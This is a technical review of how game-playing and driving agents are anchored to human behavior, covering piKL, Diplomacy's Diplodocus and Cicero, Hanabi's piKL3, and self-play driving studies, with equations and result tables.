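A player could always have avoided the penalty by copying the anchor policy, so if its regret is negligible, its penalties cannot exceed the most it could have gained in reward. This bound holds for any number of players, whether they cooperate or compete.

The second guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games, where the average policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, in which neither player can gain more than λβ by deviating. Here β is ln(1/τ), where τ is the anchor's probability of taking its least likely action. If that probability is one in a thousand, β is 6.9, and at λ = 0.01 the possible gain is at most 0.07. Bakhtin and colleagues added that in these games the policies themselves, not only their averages, converge to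 the unique equilibrium of the penalized game.

When the anchor is uniform, piKL-hedge approaches a quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to model people who make mistakes. In this equilibrium, the probability of an action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one, given that everyone else behaves in the same way. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a range from Nash equilibria, when players never explore, to purely random play, when they explore a great deal. If two mistakes are equally bad, a uniform anchor makes them equally likely, while a human anchor favors the one that people actually make. With either anchor, players under a fixed penalty never quite reach a Nash equilibrium. This always leaves an opponent something to exploit, as *NashDreamer* (2026) points out for magnetic mirror descent,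 a related method.

### An example with a worse human convention

None of these results establishes which of several conventions a cooperating pair will end up with. A small game shows what the penalty can do about that. Two players choose Left or Right at the same moment and both receive the payoff:

| | Other player chooses Left | Other player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose Left** | 1 | 0 |
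| **You choose Right** | 0 | 1.1 |

People choose Left 90% of the time, although it would be slightly better if everyone chose Right. Let *p* be the probability that each piKL player chooses Left. Left then earns *p* on average, and Right earns 1.1(1 − *p*), so the advantage of Left is 2.1*p* − 1.1. Adding the anchor's log-odds gives

ln [*p*/(1 − *p*)] = ln 9 + (2.1*p* − 1.1)/λ.

Any *p* that satisfies this equation is an equilibrium of the penalized game. Some of these equilibria are unstable and are tipping points between the stable ones. If *p* drops slightly below an unstable value, each player's response to the other lowers it further.

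| λ | Stable solutions (probability of Left) | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | none |
| 0.2 | 99.9% and 7% | 15% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% and 0.015% | 40% |

At λ = 0.5, the human convention is the only solution. A player who was sure that the other would choose Right would still choose Left half the time, because the advantage of Right, 1.1/0.5 = 2.2, only just cancels ln 9. This result depends on the human data as well as the penalty, since with a uniform anchor and the same λ, the players would choose Left only 21% of the time in the only solution.

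The second stable solution appears when λ falls to about 0.203. At λ = 0.1, a player who expects Right has an advantage of 11 on the log-odds scale for choosing Right over Left, far more than the anchor's 2.2 in favor of Left. Leonardos and Piliouras studied such jumps, in which a tiny change in a parameter creates or destroys equilibria. The general bound on distance does not predict the jump. At λ = 0.5 it allows a divergence of 2.2, which would permit a policy that chooses Right 98% of the time, with a divergence of 2.16. The convention survives at that strength because of the structure of this game, which the bound ignores.

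Left is still an equilibrium at λ = 0.1, but the penalty no longer selects it, so the outcome depends on how the players learn. piKL-hedge starts with a high temperature κ, which flattens the anchor. If κ starts at 1, the first policy chooses Left only 55% of the time, and Right becomes the better choice once the other player's probability of Left drops below 52%. A few chance moves early on can therefore lead the pair to either Left or Right. It would be safer to start at λ = 0.5 and lower it gradually, because the Left solution persists as λ falls and the players could stay with it. Leonardos and Piliouras likewise found that the whole history of the exploration rate can affect where learning ends. However, *NashDreamer* reports that no convergence proof is known for magnetic mirror descent with a gradually weakening penalty.

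A planner that controlled both players and maximized their shared reward minus both penalties would keep choosing Left at much lower values of λ. At λ = 0.1, "both Left" is worth 0.98 to it and "both Right" 0.64. Right becomes the better choice only below λ = 0.023. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) shows more generally that, for equilibria that maximize such a combined total, a designer can choose a penalty that favors a particular equilibrium of the original game.

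Theorists have also looked for conditions under which separate learners can reach only one equilibrium. In the Left/Right game, any λ above 0.525 leaves a single solution whatever the anchor, because the penalty then outweighs the players' influence on each other. *DICE* (2026), on coordination among language models, proves uniqueness with a similar argument. *Kullback-Leibler Mirror-Prox for Measure-Valued Variational Inequalities and Mean-Field Equilibria* (2026) shows that in games with so many players that no single one affects the outcome, a penalty shrinking to zero selects the equilibrium closest to the reference policy, provided there is a single closest equilibrium at a finite distance. That would be ideal for preserving conventions, but the result does not carry over to the Left/Right game, where a vanishing penalty leaves "both Right" as stable as "both Left".

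A low λ is dangerous when the simulated partner can drift away from human play along with the agent. Real people still choose Left 90% of the time, so an agent that always chooses Left earns 0.9 with them, while one that always chooses Right earns 0.11. Left is therefore the best response to people, with or without a penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues used this in a later version of piKL, in which the agent has a weak anchor itself but models the other players as having stronger ones.

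### Tree search has a similar penalty built in

Chess and Go programs such as AlphaZero plan by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many lines of play from the current position. At each position in the tree, it tries the action with the highest value of

Q(*a*) + *c* · τ(*a*) · √N / (*n*(*a*) + 1),

where *n*(*a*) is the number of times it has already tried *a*, N is the total number of tries, τ is a prior policy from a neural network and *c* is a constant. The first term favors actions that have turned out well, and the second favors actions that the prior considers likely but the search has seldom tried. The final policy gives each move a probability equal to its share of the tries.

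Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that these shares approximate the policy that maximizes

Σ π(*a*) · Q(*a*) − λ · KL(τ ‖ π),

with a λ that is proportional to *c* and shrinks roughly as 1/√N. AlphaZero's designers had arrived at their rule by hand, without this theory. It means that if τ is a clone of human players, ordinary tree search is already a human-regularized planner. Jacob and colleagues used searches of 50 playouts, for which λ is about *c*/7.

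The divergence runs in the opposite direction from piKL's. Its exact solution is proportional to τ(*a*)/(α − Q(*a*)), where α is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so bad actions lose probability more gradually than under the exponential formula. Jacob and colleagues did not find the choice of direction critical. In practice, a short search never tries some moves and so gives them zero probability. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which used this form of piKL to simulate human users for training an AI assistant, notes that a standard measure of prediction error becomes infinite if a real person makes even one such move. Like Jacob and colleagues, it avoided this problem by calculating the exact solution from the search's Q values.

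For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a family of networks that imitate players of a given rating on the website Lichess. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They then measured how often each model's most likely move matched the human's.

| Clone | Alone | With search, best *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Maia1100 (chess) | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Maia1500 (chess) | 52.4% | 52.9% |
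| Maia1900 (chess) | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go, professional games | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains are small, but the standard errors are only about 0.1 points. Search also made the models far stronger. With *c* = 2, the best setting for the last two rows, the models with search won 88% of games against the clones alone in both chess and Go. Reducing *c* to 0.5 raised the win rate to 94% in chess and 96% in Go, but the models then predicted human moves less well than the clones did.

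A planner predicts people better than a network trained only to predict them, probably because people plan too, and a network that chooses moves without planning misses some of what they work out. The gains fit this explanation. They were larger for stronger players, and for Maia1900 they rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 in the slowest ones, though the last figure has a standard error of almost 0.6. Planning alone does not make a program humanlike, however. KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, matched only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

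Newer clones have replaced these. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which was trained on Lichess games from 2023 to mid-2025. *Matilda* (2026), which also guides its search with a human policy, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human chess moves. Comparing the same clone with and without search is still informative, but the comparison concerns two-player zero-sum games, where unfamiliar conventions don't harm an agent.

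### Diplomacy and Hanabi

In no-press Diplomacy, the agent has to get along with other players. Jacob and colleagues had it look one move ahead. A clone proposed up to 30 actions for each player, a second network trained on human games estimated the value of each combination of actions, and piKL-hedge then looked for an equilibrium. The researchers placed one such agent among six clones for 700 games at each value of λ. An agent no better than the clones would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

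| λ | Share of points against six clones |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0 (ordinary hedge) | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders in 226 other games about as accurately as the clone did. Jacob and colleagues report that it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone. The ratio seems closer to 1.5 from the figures in the table, but the difference is within the margin of error. Search did not clearly improve on the clone's predictions here, whereas it did in chess and Go.

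More surprisingly, at λ = 0.001 the agent with the penalty scored higher than ordinary hedge and was also about 6% more accurate at predicting people. This is plausibly because ordinary hedge prepares for opponents who play an equilibrium, whereas clones play like people. The advantage was smaller in a mixed pool of eight agents, where the agent scored 32.9% and the best search without a penalty scored 31.3%, with standard errors of 0.7. Even the searches without a penalty had some human guidance, since the clone proposed their candidate moves. DORA, the self-play agent that learned without human data, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

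Hanabi shows most clearly how the penalty works. Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on about 236,000 two-player games from an online platform. To choose a move, the searching player samples possible hands for itself and simulates the rest of the game after each legal action, with the clone in both seats. Q(*a*) is the average result for action *a*, and the player acts according to τ(*a*) · exp(Q(*a*)/λ).

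| λ | Human moves predicted | Score, one player searches | Score, both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.81 | 8.81 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 17.71 | 21.63 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 20.02 | 22.60 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 21.16 | 23.11 |
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.56 | 20.23 |

The clone scores only 8.81 when it samples moves at random from its policy, because it eventually makes a fatal mistake. It scores 19.72 when it always takes its most likely move. When both players used search with λ = 10, the sampling clone's score rose to 15.23, and search predicted human moves at least as well as the clone did.

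The last two columns matter most because each searching player assumes that its partner will play like the clone, which is no longer true if the partner is searching too. Adding a second searcher lowered the score slightly without a penalty but raised it by almost two points at λ = 0.5. The difference is larger when all players take their most likely moves, where the second searcher lowers the score by 2.8 points at λ = 0 and raises it by 0.65 at λ = 0.5. The penalty keeps each player close enough to human play that the other's expectations stay roughly right, which a shared convention requires. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* gives the same explanation for why its agents can keep using beliefs learned from the clone. The partners in this experiment were programs built on the same clone, so it does not measure how well the agents would do with people.

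### Fixed beliefs and fixed habits

Off-belief learning and piKL both tie an agent to a fixed policy. Off-belief learning uses this policy only to interpret past actions, whereas piKL uses it to determine which actions are likely, and its equations do not specify how players should interpret one another's moves.

The two methods therefore fail in different cases. If people have no settled meaning for the light in the cat-and-dog game, a human anchor gives both codes the same weight, and piKL players could adopt either one at a low λ. Off-belief learning from a random π₀ avoids this because Bob ignores the light. But he would also ignore it if people did have a code, which piKL could learn from the anchor. The Hanabi search combines the two kinds of anchoring. It draws its imagined hands from a model of games between clones, so it interprets a hint much as a person would have meant it, and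 it also penalizes its own unusual moves.

Off-belief learning can reliably choose between equally good sides in a simultaneous game only if the moves are given an artificial order, as Hu and colleagues suggest, and π₀ leans toward one side. piKL does not require this order. If matching on either side scores 1 and people choose Left 90% of the time, "both Left" is the only stable outcome for any λ above about 0.18. At a lower λ, "both Right" is also stable. If people were evenly divided, the anchor would favor neither side. The players would choose at random for any λ above 0.5, and below that, chance events during learning would determine which side they settled on.

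## How much human data does an agent need, and is starting from it enough?

A designer with a record of human play can train a clone of the players and use it in three ways. The simplest is to start the agent from the clone and then let it learn freely by self-play. The second is to keep the clone fixed and penalize the agent throughout training for deviating from it. The third is to have the clone take the other seats while the agent learns to score as much as possible with it, which makes the agent a best response to the clone. Researchers have compared these uses in Diplomacy and Hanabi, and have tested in simulated driving how small the record can be.

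### Modeling players of different strengths

In piKL, a single anchor strength λ controls how closely both the simulated players and the agent itself stick to human play. A high λ gives a good model of people, but the agent would score more with a low one. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore let the agent's λ differ from the simulated players' in distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL). In each iteration of planning, every simulated player draws a new λ and applies the piKL formula with it. After planning, the agent chooses its real move with a low λ of its own. The other players cannot know that the agent's λ is low, so during planning its simulated counterpart varies λ as theirs do.

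In Diplomacy, the simulated players drew λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, and the agent used 0.0001. Both used higher values on the first turn, which made the agent's openings more varied and more human. The method would produce a best response to the clone if the simulated players' λ was very large and the agent's λ was zero, and it would be an ordinary equilibrium search if everyone had a tiny λ.

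A mixture of λ values also allows for large mistakes, which a single value almost rules out. Suppose the anchor gives two moves equal probability, but one is worth 0.05 less than the other. Averaged over the four λ values, a simulated player chooses the worse move 9.6% of the time, the same as with a single λ of about 0.022. If the worse move is worth 0.25 less, the player still chooses it 1.9% of the time with the mixture, but only about 0.001% of the time with the single λ.

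Bakhtin and colleagues also used DiL-piKL during training. On each turn of a self-play game, the planner computed policies for all seven players. One network learned to propose the moves the planner favored, and another learned to predict the final score from each position. The anchor stayed the same throughout, so the second network learned what a position is worth when everyone plays like a human but blunders less than the clone does. This matters in Diplomacy because some defensive lines hold only if the defenders play accurately.

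### Diplodocus in a human tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues called the resulting agent Diplodocus and trained two versions. The simulated players in Diplodocus-High's training used λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and those in Diplodocus-Low's used 0.0001 and 0.1. Both versions played in a no-press Diplomacy tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts, and two other agents. These were BRBot, an approximate best response to the clone, and DORA, which had learned by self-play without human data. Each agent played 50 of the 200 games, always as the only AI among six anonymous people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was.

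| Agent | Average score with people | Rank among 43 regular players | Average score among bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% ± 1 |

The margins are standard errors, and the ranks come from Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength and the country each player had. An average player would score 14.3%, so DORA was roughly average in this group. It trailed Diplodocus-High by 14 points, with a standard error of about 5, which is good evidence that the human data helped.

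The four-point difference between Diplodocus-High and BRBot has a standard error of almost six points, so the tournament does not show that the anchored agent is better than a best response. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the results do not prove Diplodocus stronger than the best human players either. The last column shows a clear difference between the two methods, but only in games among programs. Three experts reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each judged one of the Diplodocus agents the strongest, and each most wanted to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent.

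### Why a human start wears off

To test whether starting from human data is enough, Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent, DNVI. Its networks began as clones of human players, but it then learned by self-play without a penalty, as DORA did. During training, the researchers measured how often each agent's most likely order matched the human player's in about 630 games that the clone had not learned from. They also measured each agent's score against six human-like search agents. All the agents used the same search settings in this comparison, so the differences came from training.

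DNVI moved away from human play during training. Diplodocus-High greatly improved its score while its predictions stayed accurate, and finished far ahead of DNVI on both measures. In the pool of bots, DNVI scored 15%, only two percentage points more than DORA. A DNVI variant scored 20% because its self-play games kept using the original human network to propose moves. The researchers had frozen that network to limit drift, so it partly served as an anchor.

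Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, made a cleaner comparison in two-player Hanabi. They trained eight agents from the same clone and changed only the weight on the penalty for diverging from it. The penalty uses KL(τ ‖ π), the reverse of piKL's, so it grows quickly if the agent stops taking an action that people often take. The weight is the penalty's share of the training objective, from 0 to 1, and its values are not comparable with piKL's λ.

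| Weight on the penalty | Human moves predicted | Perfect games with itself (of 5,000) | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicted 67.4% of human moves and averaged 19.53 points when paired with itself. The agent trained with no penalty beat that average and never scored below 13 in 5,000 games, so it had learned to play well. But it scored poorly with the clone it had started from, and the more strongly anchored its partner was, the worse they scored together, because it had replaced its human conventions with others. A penalty weight of 0.01 did not prevent this, while a weight of 0.70 preserved the conventions but also many of the clone's fatal mistakes.

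All the agents moved away from the clone in the first few updates, probably because the network that estimates the value of a position was still untrained. The agents with strong penalties then moved back toward human play, while those with weaker penalties kept drifting. When Dizdarević and colleagues removed the penalty from their main training set-up, the agents also lost much of their skill and could no longer play well with anyone, which makes their failure to coordinate in that set-up harder to interpret.

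Starting from human data can be enough under favorable conditions. In the driving game, keeping right is the best response for a learner that begins by keeping right 90% of the time, so it has no incentive to change. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) proved a more general result in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. In their setup, two players begin with arbitrary policies. The designer replaces the players' actions with the correct ones in every situation where the existing convention has been observed, and the players then take turns adopting a best response to each other.

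The theorem applies to games in which, whenever one player moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response also moves closer to it. In these games, observations never prevent an agent from reaching the right convention if its starting point would have led there anyway, and some observations lead it there from starting points that would otherwise have missed. But the proof assumes that best responses always converge and that the observed players already follow an equilibrium. Human play in Diplomacy or Hanabi contains many mistakes, so an agent can improve on it by changing its play, and in correcting the mistakes it may also change the conventions.

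Lerer and Peysakhovich also identified a risk in giving the human data a constant weight throughout training. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. The outcome is stable if all five choose A or all five choose B. If the designer forces one agent always to choose A, a new stable outcome appears in which the other four choose B. To avoid this, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest gradually reducing the data's influence during training, although a constant weight caused no visible problems in their experiments.

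### What piKL3 achieved with Hanabi players

The Hanabi agent piKL3, from *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, combines an anchor with a best response. Its designers first trained a clone on about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, in which people averaged 15.88 points. They then built the agent in three steps:

1. Simulated players searched with piKL, using λ values centered on 1, 2, 5 and 10, and played 250,000 new games. A network learned to imitate these players, which gave a model of people at several levels of skill.
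2. The agent learned a best response to that model, with a small penalty for leaving the original clone.
3. In real games, the agent searched before each move but departed from the policy of step 2 only if another move looked much better. This was to prevent blunders in positions that had not come up in training.

The researchers compared piKL3 with a plain best response to the clone, trained without any penalty. They expected the plain version to exploit oddities of the clone that real people do not share. In the first experiment, 56 testers each played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The players could not chat and did not know who their partners were.

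| Testers (number) | With a human expert | With plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The two agents differ by 0.45 points, which is much less than the standard error of the difference. The gap comes to 25 points over 56 games, and 20 of those points came from the two newcomers. Among beginners and intermediate players, the plain best response did slightly better. piKL3 leads human experts by more, 2.64 points, but the standard error of that lead is about 1.9 if the groups are treated as independent. The study therefore suggests, but does not establish, that piKL3 is a better partner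 than an expert for a random player.

The last row shows the value of shared conventions more clearly. Experts averaged 23.14 with other experts, whom they had not met in the experiment, and almost four points less with piKL3. The researchers note that keen players follow a few well-known systems of conventions and that many play on other sites, so the training data contained few of their games.

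In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.23 over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the plain best response. With piKL3, 31.9% of games were perfect, compared with 22.5% for the plain best response. The published p-values are 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games, so neither difference is significant at the 5% level. The standard errors imply that these are one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double both values.

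Even if the advantage is real, nobody knows which of the three steps produced it, because the researchers lacked the resources to test them separately. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and had time to get used to it, so the experiment does not measure how well they would play together at a first meeting. It also does not show how many games an agent needs, because both agents learned from the same 240,000.

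### How small can the record be?

Lerer and Peysakhovich found that 20 observations were enough in a simple traffic game. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, adds a reward for matching a small sample of existing behavior to ordinary self-play:

[expected reward of π] + λ Σ ln π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over the observed pairs of situation *s* and action *a*. There is no cloned anchor, because the agent learns from the observations directly. In the game, ten agents drove around a grid to reach their goals, and they lost points for colliding. Ordinary self-play produced agents that kept left in some runs and agents that kept right in others. The researchers then trained a new agent with two observations of each of the ten drivers and placed it among nine drivers from an existing group. It usually learned the correct side. A clone trained on the same 20 observations could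 not drive well.

The agent needs so few observations because it has to learn only which side people use, and it works out the rest through practice. In another game, a speaker has 20 symbols with which to tell a listener which of three landmarks is the goal. There are 20 · 19 · 18 = 6,840 possible codes, but one observation for each landmark is enough to identify the code in use. Again, a small sample helped the agents reach high scores, while a listener trained only to imitate failed.

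A sample can also lead agents to a convention that self-play would miss. In a hunting game, two agents earn five points each if they step on a stag together, but each can gather plants alone for one point. Self-play never found joint hunting, because hunting is useless until the partner hunts too. Agents given a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned to hunt. But the partners in all three games were programs that already followed a consistent convention, whereas people vary more and make mistakes.

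Dizdarević and colleagues set a harder test, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2). They gave designers 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player Hanabi games from hanab.live, where players follow the documented H-Group conventions. The designers' agents then play with hidden bots trained on the full collection of more than 147,000 games. These bots are human-regularized agents that began as clones of human players and were trained to stay close to the clones' play as they improved.

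| Agent | Human games in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone | small sample | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Clone as start and anchor | small sample | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Best response to clone | small sample | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to clone | full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

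In the two-player game, off-belief learning used no human data and did better than every method that used the small sample. The clone was so poor that anchoring an agent to it helped little. A best response to the same clone scored much higher than the anchored agent with two players but lower with three. The two methods also used different kinds of network, so these results don't show which makes better use of a small sample.

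With the full collection of data, the best response gained 3 points in the two-player game and almost 7 in the three-player game, overtaking off-belief learning. Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because the agent then learned from the same games as the bots. The bots are also an imperfect stand-in for people. They predict 63% of human moves in the two-player game but only 43% or 44% in the three-player game. In one game the researchers examined move by move, the bots followed the H-Group conventions 88% of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues say the bots still have to be tested in games with people.

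### Driving with a little human data, or none

Self-driving cars share the road with people, and a reward can capture only some of what those people expect. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, rewarded simulated cars only for reaching their destinations. They trained a clone on about 30 minutes of human driving (200 nine-second recordings) and used it as an anchor during self-play. They then tested one car at a time in 10,000 new scenes where the other cars replayed recorded human movements.

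| Training | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 43.95% | 14.40% | 19.05% |
| Self-play, no anchor | 67.40% | 27.30% | 7.00% |
| Self-play with anchor | 76.30% | 14.65% | 9.25% |
| Anchor, trained among recorded drivers | 72.65% | 11.35% | 11.90% |

The anchor roughly halved collisions with recorded drivers. When driving with copies of themselves, cars with the anchor reached their goals 86.73% of the time and cars without it 85.70%, so the benefit came mainly with unfamiliar partners. Cars with the anchor left the road slightly more often. The human data contained such errors, since replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road in more than 12% of cases, but self-play corrected most of them.

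In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of human data. Their agents practiced for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, compared with 140 million steps in the earlier study. The policies started from scratch and used the human clone only as an anchor.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
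|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Thirty minutes of data thus cut at-fault collisions with recorded drivers by two thirds, and more data helped little. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The anchored cars also drove less aggressively, averaging 64 steps per trip, compared with 38 for the unanchored cars. These agents did not start from a policy trained on human data, so an agent can acquire human habits from an anchor alone. In the Hanabi experiment, starting from such a policy did not preserve human habits without an anchor.

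Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents among recorded drivers, which is close to a best response to the human record. These agents caused fewer collisions in that setting (0.2% to 0.3%) but more among copies of themselves (0.8% to 1.2%). Recorded cars don't react, so an agent that learns only among them gets no practice with drivers who adjust to it. For the same reason, neither driving study shows how people would respond to these agents on a road. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

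The 30-minute figure also leaves out some human information. Every training scene, including those used for self-play without an anchor, took its road map, starting positions and destinations from real recordings. A car that starts in the correct lane, facing the right way and heading for a place where a person drove, already has a strong hint about which side of the road to use.

Other designers put the conventions into the reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained Gigaflow in 2025 by self-play without human driving data, and *SPACeR* (2025) cites it as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies. Cornelisse and colleagues note that Gigaflow required nine individually tuned reward terms and deliberate variation of the training conditions. The designers' knowledge of good driving thus replaced the recordings. *SPACeR* instead anchors its policy to a large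 pretrained driving model.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives a more mixed picture of driving without human data. Its agents were trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using ideas from Gigaflow, but did not match Gigaflow's performance. The cars almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without colliding. But they ignored stop signs and found ways around the reward for stopping at traffic lights. They also relied too much on others to make room, which is reasonable when the other drivers are copies of the same agent but dangerous when they are people.

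Some later systems reduce the need for recordings in other ways. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving policy to a new city through self-play on the city's map, without demonstrations from that city. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each type with its own rewards and physics, without human trajectories or recorded starting positions.

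### What the rules leave open

Whether an agent needs human data depends on how much of the right behavior follows from the rules and the reward. In two-player Hanabi, much of it does because hints are always true, so off-belief learning can do well.

Entropy-regularized training shows the limit of relying on the rules alone. Forkel and colleagues proved that with a large enough entropy bonus, an idealized version of the training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. Separately trained agents are therefore compatible, as they are in Hanabi. But left and right are interchangeable in the driving game, so the policy has to choose each side half the time, and a pair of such drivers would score only 0.5. These agents cannot follow the human convention because the equal treatment of options that makes them compatible also keeps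 them from favoring one side.

The bonus can also fail when the rules do favor one solution. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports that in a game of aligning cards, agents from different runs still did worse together than with their own partners, even at a bonus coefficient of 100,000. In Overcooked V2, the gap closed only when the bonus made the agents much worse at the game.

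A small sample of human behavior can settle one simple choice that the rules leave open. An agent needs a larger sample when there are many conventions and their meaning depends on earlier events, because seeing one convention reveals little about the others. In AH2AC2, a clone trained on the small two-player sample predicted 46% of human moves, while one trained on the full collection predicted 67%. Mistakes in the data matter less when the reward can correct them, as it did for cars that left the road. But a reward for winning at Diplomacy would not correct an agent's misunderstanding of an English word if its copies misunderstood the word in the same way.

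## How did Cicero combine human conventions with planning and dialogue?

Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, so it has to negotiate with people in English. Earlier negotiating agents that practiced by self-play drifted into language nobody could interpret. Cicero's designers at Meta therefore never trained its language on the reward for winning. One part of the system learned to write messages by imitating people, while a separate planner chooses Cicero's moves and which moves the messages should be about.

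Both parts learned from 125,261 human games played on webDiplomacy.net. In 40,408 of these games the players exchanged messages, almost 13 million in total.

### Predicting the other players' moves

As Bakhtin and colleagues describe it, Cicero starts each turn by using a behavior-cloned model to predict the players' orders from the board, the recent moves and its conversations. piKL uses these predictions as its anchor policies, so a new message can change the whole plan by changing the anchor.

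Meta's *CICERO* (2022) concludes that an agent relying on imitation alone is weak and highly exploitable. In one position, the clone gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to do so, and the clone gave the Belgium convoy an 85% chance. Human players rarely send such thanks without an agreement, so the clone had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

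piKL corrects the clone by also considering what each player stands to gain. Conversations in Diplomacy are private, so Cicero runs the algorithm separately with each of the six other players, using only the messages it has exchanged with that player. Otherwise its model of an enemy could react to a plan the enemy had never heard. The simulated players draw their anchor strength from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, which Cicero scales up when the value of the position is uncertain. It then merges the six predictions into one, giving more weight to moves that players tend to coordinate.

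Finally, Cicero picks the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003,

where *u*(*a*) is its expected share of the points and τ(*a*) is the probability that a person in its place would choose *a* after the same conversation. This is a weak anchor. If people would choose one action a hundred times less often than another, the penalty is only 0.003 · ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero will still choose the rarer action if it adds more than 1.4 percentage points to its expected share. The conversation thus has more influence on what Cicero expects of others than on what it does itself.

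### How a reply changes the plan

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Cicero, as France, is fighting England. Cicero has proposed a truce that would free England to fight Russia and France to fight Italy. They compared three possible replies:

| England's reply | Cicero's prediction | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Will leave the English Channel if the French fleet withdraws | England leaves (85%) | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies off the coast |
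| Refuses, because it does not trust France | England attacks (about 90%) | Attack Edinburgh and keep the armies on the coast |
| Will leave if France moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Not reported | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

The first two replies have their usual human meanings, which the clone learned from the record, and the plan changes to match. In the third case, the planner rejects the terms because vacating Kiel and Holland would leave France too vulnerable. To protect itself from lies, Cicero checks whether the other player would benefit from breaking the apparent agreement, but it has no explicit test for whether a message is a lie.

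### Turning plans into messages

Bakhtin and colleagues pretrained the 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model on internet text and then fine-tuned it to predict the messages in the human games. They also set it to imitate players in roughly the top fifth by rating. The model takes as input the conversation, the board and an intent, which is a set of planned actions for the sender and the recipient. If the intent has the recipient supporting Cicero's move into Bulgaria, for example, the model might generate a message requesting that support.

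The human games did not include intents, so the researchers inferred them with another model trained to predict orders from conversations. The orders that players went on to give did not always show what they had intended when they wrote a message, because players sometimes lied or later changed their minds. The researchers left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, which they identified by estimating how likely the victim was to send a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" afterward. They also ended each conversation at the message in question and added invented messages in which both sides confirmed the plan. On 194 hand-labeled messages, the inferred orders matched the content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

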